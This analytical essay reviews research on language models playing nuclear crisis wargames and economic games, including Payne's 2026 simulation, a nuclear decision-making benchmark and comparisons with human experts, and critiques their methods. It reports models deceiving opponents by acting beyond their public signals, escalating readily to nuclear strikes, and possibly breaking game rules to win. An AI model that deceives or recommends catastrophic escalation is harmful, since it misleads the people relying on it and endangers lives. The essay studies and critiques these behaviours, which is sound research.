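The 2024 simulation by Rivera and co-authors had eight nation agents. Most models escalated, in sudden jumps with no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Payne's study of February 2026 gave newer models a single opponent and up to 40 turns, and let them explain their decisions at much greater length.

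### Payne's simulation

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led Alpha, a state with better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other led Beta, which had the larger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

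On every turn, a model first reflected on the situation and on how far it could trust its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, and neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn. Payne measured deception by the gap between signal and action.

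The models chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. A first tactical nuclear strike was 450, and a threat to destroy cities was 850.

After each turn, the program moved territory towards the side with the higher action, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two sides' actions. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Each nuclear action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally rising by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the rise was an accident.

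### Support for theory, and results against it

Payne sees support for Schelling in the way models managed their credibility. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At escalation levels between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and opponents that had learned to trust it failed to adjust. Schelling argued that a leader can gain by seeming irrational. Gemini similarly described its own unpredictability as useful in 29 per cent of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did so.

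Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, described a crisis as a ladder that both sides climb. He argued that a side has "escalation dominance" if it can credibly go a step higher than its opponent is willing to go. The models wrote about rungs and thresholds, and Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by climbing to high rungs early. Payne thinks this confirms Kahn's main insight.

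Two findings relate to Jervis's work on misperception. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next actions by 43 points on average, and models interpreted accidents as deliberate. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts included a suggestion to consider doing so.

Some of this support comes from how the simulation was programmed. Because it awards territory to the side with the higher action, a model that escalates readily will tend to win, so its victories can't confirm Kahn. The games do show that Claude acted on this incentive, while GPT-5.2 mostly did not in open-ended games. The evidence from misread accidents has a similar problem. Each model received a record that marked large jumps as going beyond the opponent's stated intent and kept the worst of them under "significant past deceptions". The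 record did not distinguish accidents from lies, so a model that blamed its opponent may have been repeating the label.

Payne reports that, contrary to theory, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, we will do Y", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. But the other 73 per cent includes opponents that stayed at the same level, so the count does not show how many threats provoked counter-escalation. It also needs to be compared with turns on which nobody made a threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, and deterrence theory predicts that threats from such a player will fail.

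No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times. Payne suggests that training may let models learn to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a side that concedes loses territory to any opponent that does not, and gets nothing in return. Testing whether models can concede would require a game in which conceding sometimes benefits the side that concedes. For example, a side that settled could keep 40 per cent of the disputed territory, while a crisis that went on too long would leave both sides with nothing.

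The most widely reported finding is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Payne counts every action at 450 or above, which includes the threats at 850 and 950, so the true share may be a little lower. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

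### The deadline effect

Nine games had no limit except the general maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak of escalation was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. On the last turn of one game it was losing, GPT-5.2 correctly applied the first step of backward induction when it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike, which won it the game.

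Payne calls this a natural experiment, but notes in a footnote that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. The table shows what else changed for GPT-5.2.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt puts at stake | GPT-5.2's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies may defect | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Status as a rising or declining power | 175–450 |
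| Resource race | Turn 15 | Winner takes all the minerals | 450–725 |
| Standoff | Turn 12 | Territory vital to national security | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | Turn 20 | The end of the government and of independence | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | Turn 15 | Annihilation | 950–1,000 |

The two scenarios that threaten the state's existence both have deadlines, so fear of destruction could explain part of the difference. The resource race is the best evidence for Payne's interpretation, because GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons when only minerals were at stake.

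A known last turn did not have this effect on its own. The models were told about the 40-turn maximum in the open-ended games too. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran to turn 40 and neither side went above 125, although one was behind. If GPT-5.2 always reasoned backward from a known last turn, the losing side should have escalated at the end. Claude did so in another open-ended game, where it signalled 175 on turn 40 and then played 850. GPT-5.2 may do so only when the prompt spells out the consequences of losing at the deadline.

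Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program did not enforce the deadline, even though the prompt stated that survival required striking first. This comparison within a single scenario is stronger evidence than the comparison between scenarios, but he does not give the number of games, and the scenario is not on his list of open-ended ones. Playing every scenario with and without a deadline, with nothing else changed, would isolate the deadline's effect.

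### Prompts that supply the logic

The first-strike prompt meets both conditions for preemption because an attack is imminent and the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". The danger is far above any plausible fear threshold, and the prompt also includes the conclusion: "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A model would therefore strike first whether it weighed the danger or merely followed the prompt's suggestion.

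Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 of one such game. Its explanation began with the claim that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats the prompt word for word. The explanation also mentioned that the opponent had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, which Gemini could only have learned from the game. So Gemini may have been responding to its opponent as well as to the prompt, and the attack alone doesn't show which had more influence.

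Other prompts raise the same difficulty. Payne tested the theory that rising powers attack while they have a window of opportunity. He found reasoning of the type "this opportunity may not come again" in every power-transition game and counts it as strong support. But Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states" that phrase. When Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", it was quoting the leader's profile. The regime-survival prompt even includes an argument against the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons. It mentions the taboo and then adds that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation.

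Payne anticipates the objection and replies that models need a recognisable setting, that each model played both Alpha and Beta, and that three models given identical prompts behaved in three very different ways. Those differences show that the prompts did not determine the outcome, but the prompts could still have suggested the reasoning that the models had in common, since models can differ in how readily they follow a suggestion.

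Claude provides the best evidence that a model can resist a scenario's influence. In a first-strike game that it went on to win, it opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, explaining that its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps". That phrase comes from its state profile, while the scenario reports "high confidence" in the warning, so Claude relied on the more cautious of two conflicting statements.

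A better test would give the model the facts without the advice. Four versions of the prompt could combine a high or low probability of attack with a large advantage in striking first or none. An agent that follows the logic of preemption should strike often only when an attack is likely and striking first brings a large advantage. A fifth version could keep both of those conditions and add a sentence that recommends patience. If the strikes stopped, the advice in the original prompt probably accounted for many of the original strikes.

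### Training text or objectives

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the escalation comes from the texts models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, but much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts do not enter the training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but acknowledge that nobody can say with confidence how a model weighs such material.

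League and Dawson instead propose that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They played three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

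They also say that a few runs of three cases are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Unlike Payne's games, their first two had no specified goals and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference could have produced the restraint.

The two explanations are compatible. An objective may make a model look for a way to win, and its training text may lead it to consider missiles before mediation. Training text that leans towards coercion can't easily explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently in the same open-ended scenarios, because both were presumably trained on Schelling. Payne hypothesizes that a later stage of training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that a deadline could overcome.

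Three experiments would help to decide:

- **Objective and menu.** The same models play the same crisis with and without an explicit objective, and with either a menu or free choice of moves. With 50 games in each of the four combinations, a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 60 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance.
- **Training text.** Researchers take a model with public weights and train one copy further on writing about deterrence, a second on writing about de-escalation, and a third on unrelated text of the same length. All three then play with and without the objective. If Panda and Reddie are right, the copies should differ under the same instructions.
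- **A peaceful route to the objective.** Red has to secure its claim, but the rules make a negotiated settlement the most likely way to do so. A model that still escalates is not simply pursuing its objective.

### The same problem in another language

Touchent used prompts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese for the contest in which Alpha's rival cannot retaliate, to vary the wording while keeping the strategic problem the same. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch.

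| Prompt | Alpha loses unless it launches | Neither side is ahead | Alpha is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |

Sonnet launched less often in both languages as launching became less necessary, so its choices responded to the strategic situation. In Japanese, however, it rarely launched unless Alpha would otherwise lose.

Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using the scenario in which Alpha is already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. Since the English prompt was the same in both cases, a poor translation can't explain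 the first gap. But adding the instruction to reason in English to the original English prompt also raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though the instruction had no strategic content.

The explanations changed along with the choices. When Alpha was already winning, 80 per cent of Sonnet's Japanese responses used words about morality, harm to people or excess, compared with 43 per cent of its English ones, although the prompts contained no such words. Among the 30 English responses, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 that used such words and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent chose the list of words after reading the responses and does not claim that the words caused the restraint.

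This gives some support to the view that escalation depends on a model's training text. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English text does, and that reasoning in Japanese evokes those associations. But five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 13 per cent of Japanese runs and 53 per cent of English runs when it was already winning, but it launched in every French and Portuguese run.

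### Framing and reciprocity in the Greenland simulation

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, varied the framing of a real dispute over the United States' attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English games, emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation almost to its original level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of games.

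Unlike a change of language, these framings carry strategic information. If coercion is a real possibility, Denmark has more to fear, so both preemption and reciprocity could justify a tougher response. A model may likewise infer from legal language that breaking the rules will have serious consequences. A shift in behaviour may therefore be reasonable. To find out how much of the shift comes from tone, researchers could state the probability of coercion as a number and keep it constant while varying how alarming the surrounding text is.

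Adl and Williams also tried to estimate the motives behind the choices. They assumed five motives: material gain, reciprocity, equality, respect for norms and consistency with commitments. They then used each model's actions to infer how much weight it seems to place on each motive. Suppose the United States threatens Denmark with tariffs, and retaliating would cost Denmark more than appealing to an international body. If a model playing Denmark often retaliates anyway, material gain can't explain its choices, so the estimate has to put more weight on reciprocity or another motive.

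Such a weight is estimated from the model's choices rather than its words, but it depends on the list of motives being complete. When every side escalates each round, a model that escalates out of habit will seem to be reciprocating. The five motives do not include persistence, so its effect could be counted as reciprocity. Randomising the other side's last move would separate the two, as it would in the two-move games.

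### Small changes in wording and more recent models

The largest test of nuclear choices comes from the data company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts. They created 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences to some prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in these the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

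Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, because Payne's is a share of games rather than decisions. The two sides in Payne's study together made an average of about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The opponents, the contest for territory or the prompts could explain the rest of the gap. Differences in the models tested are less likely to explain all of it, because both studies included GPT-5.2.

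Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use. Together they made up between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. In some versions, Jensen and colleagues added one sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another that raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the combined rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change in the other five models. Most of the models therefore did not simply adopt a suggestion from the prompt, at least when it was two sentences long, though Payne's first-strike prompt is far more forceful.

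The country the model advised made a bigger difference. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also cautions that the benchmark cannot determine why the models differ.

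Models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single playthrough of a crisis is therefore weak evidence about a model's strategy, and Payne had only one to three games for most combinations of opponents and deadline type.

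The follow-up also bears on whether a menu of moves encourages escalation, a question that League and Dawson left open. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a sample of prompts again, adding "None of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 28 of 72 on other subjects, and described what they would do instead. Only one of these 40 proposals involved nuclear weapons. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two expert readers judged the proposal closest to the option the model had previously chosen most often. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The menu seems to have had a modest effect on these single questions, although the models had still read the listed options before rejecting them.

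## Whether the reasoning resembles that of human decision-makers

Payne compared his models with the theories of Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, not with people who had played the same crises. Comparing models with people requires first choosing which people, because the rational actor of game theory, students in a laboratory, security experts in a wargame and leaders inside a government behave differently. A model that becomes more like one of them may become less like another.

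In a guessing game called the beauty contest, language models can play well against people without playing like them. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, they average about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium. People average about 37. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and co-authors in which leading models guessed about 18, roughly as far from the human average as from the equilibrium. Against people, 18 would beat both 37 and 0, because two thirds of the human average is about 25.

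A model that attacks in round 1 because the last round is known in advance acts as backward induction predicts, so it looks unlike most human beginners.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. These tendencies can conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, so the model was further from the theoretical solution than people were. One of the studies found that in the ultimatum game, models with stronger reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

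Teo proposes an explanation for the differences: human play is the classical solution plus a correction, because people can't do all the computation the theory requires. On this account, a model retrieves the classical solution from its training text, so its play has no correction. GPT-3.5's 65 per cent cooperation rate is hard to reconcile with this, since the prisoner's dilemma is the most familiar game and its textbook answer is to defect. The proposal better fits o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost never cooperated in Zheng and colleagues' single-round games.

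The review is better evidence for the direction of the differences than for their size. Teo relied largely on abstracts, which rarely give comparable figures. Two of the fifteen studies had no human players, and another measured how people play against models.

### Experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed comparison of language models with experts. In its wargame, Chinese maritime militia vessels confront a US carrier group near Taiwan, and teams advise the president in two moves. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then plan a response after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The 214 human players, in 48 teams, had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia. Each model played 80 games and wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team.

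The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did. It also gives the chance of an aggressive second move, depending on the first.

| Players | Actions that match | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
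| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

Which model most resembles the human experts depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but its second move depended much less on its first than theirs did (a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 29 for the experts). GPT-4 came closest to the experts on this second measure, with a gap of 26 points.

Both measures are also rough. An action "matches" if the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams the test could easily miss a gap of 15 points. An earlier version of the study, which Lamparth and colleagues presented at a conference, had 107 experts in 21 teams and found 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. Its list of aggressive second moves includes defending and gathering foreign intelligence, leaving only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, which helps explain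 why every team looks so aggressive in the second move.

The simulated discussions differed from the human ones more than the choices did. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, neither description significantly changed what the team did. A team of human pacifists would very likely act differently from a team of human sociopaths.

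The discussions looked more human with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but the number of actions matching the experts' fell from 16 to 10. Longer discussions made both models about as aggressive as the experts, but also led them to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts. All three models tested are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to argue more convincingly.

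### Students in crisis exercises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with less experienced people. Groups of MBA students in the United States had taken part in four exercises, on the Middle East, the US–China–Taiwan conflict, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group played a government or organisation and in every round made an economic, a security and a political choice. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, received the same briefings and options.

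In the first round, the models matched the students' choice in 25 per cent (Grok) to 54 per cent (Gemini) of cases. In the second, they did so in 16 to 33 per cent. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models approximate human decisions at first and then diverge from them as the situation becomes more complex.

The second-round figures are about what guessing would produce. Each choice had three to six options, so a random player would agree with the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. But the drop may have simpler causes than complexity. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The students also heard and discussed the results of round 1 before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt a model chooses for both rounds at once and can't respond to those results.

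Even Gemini's 54 per cent agreement with the students is hard to judge, because only one group of students made each decision and nobody knows how often a second group would have chosen the same. If two student groups would agree about half the time, Gemini matches the students about as well as they would match each other.

The study also used GPT-4o to sort the models' explanations by themes from international relations theory. About a third fell mainly under "strategic stability and de-escalation", and Solopova and colleagues report little adversarial reasoning. However, that theme also covers deterrence, the balance of power and the security dilemma, so it could include arguments for striking first out of fear. Despite the cooperative language, the models' actions became more severe from the first round to the second, as the students' did. The published theme figures cover only the models,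 so they can't show whether the students reasoned in the same way.

### Averages, spread and learning

A model can match the average behaviour of a human group and still represent the group poorly. Suppose 40 per cent of people always attack and 60 per cent never do, while a model attacks at random, with a 40 per cent chance each round. In a single round, pairs of people and pairs of model copies go to war equally often. Over ten rounds, 36 per cent of the human pairs stay at peace throughout, because both members are peaceful, but two copies of the model would do so in only about one game in 27,000.

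In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small models play 100 rounds of the game, either with one partner throughout or with partners that supposedly changed. They compared the results with a 2022 experiment on people by Montero-Porras and co-authors. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for people and three of the models.

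| Players | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1 | 28.5 |
| Phi | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma | 93 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100 | 100 |

People cooperated far more with a partner they would meet again, whereas Phi cooperated more with a partner it would not meet again. Their average cooperation rates across the two conditions were still close, at 39 per cent for Phi and 42 per cent for people.

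The study is weak evidence about models in general. The five models are small and old, and Gao and Raffo appear to have run a single 100-round game per model and condition. The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Qwen's perfect cooperation is weak evidence of how it would respond to a partner that defects, because it never played against one.

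Variation between people is harder to reproduce than their average behaviour. In the beauty contest, human guesses form several clusters, as if some people reason one step ahead and others two. Each of the Qwen models that Teo tested settled on one or two numbers, and the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, only scattered the guesses around the same point. When Teo pooled models of different sizes and settings, a standardised measure of spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200. The similarity is shallow, though, because a mixture of large and small models differs from a mixture of people who reason more or fewer steps ahead.

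Teo also compared how contributions in the common-pool game changed over time. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Yet when Teo asked the largest model how much it would give at different levels of contribution by the others, it said it would give 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who adjust to others. Teo concludes that the model responds to others' contributions much as people do but doesn't update its beliefs as the game goes on.

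The missing spread could explain part of this. If four players each contribute 10 tokens in the first round and then match the average of the other three, their contributions stay at 10. If one of them gives nothing in every round, the other three drop to 6.7 in the second round and 4.4 in the third. Human groups often contain such a free rider, but Teo's groups consisted of four copies of one model with the same settings, so the agents may have had little to react to. Putting different models in the same group would show whether contributions then decline.

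*Cross-Centaur* (2026), a paper on modelling individual people's decisions, points out that developers train language models to generate text, not to mimic human decision-making. Researchers have to test whether a model can stand in for people separately for each use.

### Historians also work from words

An obvious objection to doubting models' explanations is that historians also have to infer why leaders acted from their speeches, memoranda and memoirs. If such evidence is good enough for people, it seems unfair to demand more from a language model.

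Psychological research strengthens this objection. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The models that favoured the letter A in Sobotka and colleagues' games behaved in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched those of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that both groups draw on common beliefs about what makes people act. This is close to the charge that models recite plausible reasons from their training text.

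But historians rarely rely on one person's account. In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy obscured Washington's promise to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had changed the text to hide this. Historians could also compare the memoir with the president's secret recordings and Soviet diplomatic cables, and they could see why the Kennedys had an interest in hiding the deal. And they know from research and their own lives how people behave when they are afraid of looking weak.

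Researchers can check a model against its incentives in a limited sense. They set the game's payoffs, so they know them more exactly than any historian knows what a leader stood to gain. But they don't know whether the model is pursuing those payoffs or giving the kind of answer that its training rewarded. Rewording the prompt helps because, as Jensen and colleagues argue, answers that reflect a stable tendency shouldn't change with the wording.

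A model's hidden chain of thought and its activations are the closest equivalents to a human decision-maker's private records. Outsiders can't read either for the strongest commercial models. Researchers who have access have some advantages over historians studying the archives of a crisis such as July 1914, because they can alter a belief and see whether the choice changes, or repeat the decision a thousand times.

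The largest difference is that language models and people lack a shared psychology. When an official writes that he acted out of fear, general knowledge about people makes the claim plausible before anyone checks the archives. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of what usually leads a language model to attack. Some human psychology may carry over to the characters that models play, but researchers would have to establish that for each case.

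The objection is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a model's explanation simply because it consists of words or could be wrong, but the explanation still needs the checks that historians apply to people's explanations.

### What a simulated leader lacks

A government leader in a crisis may be afraid, exhausted and worried about the next election. A prompt can describe these conditions, but the model is not in that position. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model never starts a game with a grudge against the person running it or a liking for another player. People also forget, and even the best-informed expert knows far less than a model, which Cohen counts as a disadvantage for the model. An experimenter could delete parts of the record from the prompt, but Cohen says it is unclear what people forget and how accurately they remember the rest.

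*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that two supposed strengths of AI, its speed and its lack of emotion, may be weaknesses in a crisis. Leaders often need to imagine the other side's position, understand the harm a war would do beyond material losses, and give tempers time to cool, and a fast, unemotional player may do none of these.

A condition that models lack, such as fear, matters only if it changes decisions. In the preemptive strike game, the risk of being attacked mattered more than fear, so a model that responds to that risk might match people's decisions. Human wargame players also lack some of these conditions, because their decisions put no real city at risk.

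Describing a condition in the prompt tests what the model predicts a person in that condition would do. If an experimenter tells an agent that it hasn't slept for two days, it may imitate the way novels portray a tired president. To check such a simulation, researchers would need to compare the size of the effect with that of real sleep loss on people in the same game. The simulated pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan Strait wargame would have failed such a test.

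Comparing a model with human decision-makers is also difficult because a government's decision can differ from what any one of its members wants. The Decoder quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the Taiwan Strait study, as saying, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay." A model that reasoned like LeMay would resemble a real leader, but its choices could still differ from his government's. In 1962 he pressed President Kennedy to bomb Cuba, but Kennedy listened to other advisers and chose a blockade. Using a separate agent for each adviser may help to model how a group reaches a decision. In one of the bargaining studies that Teo reviews, systems of several agents reproduced human behaviour with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for single models.

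Experimenters could add domestic audiences in a similar way. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, domestic legitimacy made up 13 to 21 per cent of the secondary themes in the models' explanations, although no voter could punish them. Experimenters could give a group of other agents the power to remove a leader who backs down in public, then see whether the threat of removal changed the leader's choices as well as its language.

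### Generating hypotheses and advising governments

How closely a simulation needs to resemble human decision-makers depends on its purpose. Panda and Reddie's article in War on the Rocks distinguishes wargames used to train people from those used to answer a question. In training, a model can be useful without resembling any leader. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, describes seminars in which language models sped up adjudication (determining what each move achieves) while students still made the decisions.

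The case for giving language models a larger role in wargames rests on cost and access. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that foreign policy would benefit from a more diverse set of ideas if more academics, citizens and officials could use these tools in analytical wargames. But that diversity would have to come mainly from the people. The models in Solopova and colleagues' study agreed slightly more with one another than with the students, so many runs may produce the same few ideas.

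Those ideas can still be worth testing on people. In Chupilkin's games, for instance, wars became less common in round 1 when agents knew they could exchange messages later. An experiment could test whether people behave the same way by telling half the pairs, before the first move, that they will be able to talk from round 2. The hypothesis would be useful whatever process in the models produced it, because the evidence would come from people.

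Cohen has a more fundamental objection to using models as players. She doubts that they will ever conduct a matrix wargame, in which players argue about what their moves would achieve, the way professionals conduct one. In her view, good wargames study how people reach decisions more than they study outcomes, so generating many outcomes easily does not serve their main purpose. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret or follow the rules when breaking them would help it win. Her argument does not justify the word "ever", since a future model might reproduce the relevant behaviour without sharing human motives. But her point about process applies to any study that reports only how often simulated wars broke out.

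Running more games doesn't show whether an agent decides as human leaders would. If an agent attacks in 400 of 1,000 games, its true attack rate is almost certainly within about 3 percentage points of 40 per cent. But that estimate applies only to that model with that prompt, and real leaders in the same situation might attack in 5 per cent of cases.

Lamparth and colleagues advise policymakers to be cautious about giving models autonomy or following their strategic recommendations. The right standard for recommendations is their quality, not how closely the model resembles a human, because an adviser that never tires or holds a grudge could give better advice. Human-like reasoning is essential when a government uses a simulated leader to predict what a real one will do. The most direct test would be to record such predictions before the real government acts, then compare their accuracy with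 that of human analysts' predictions.
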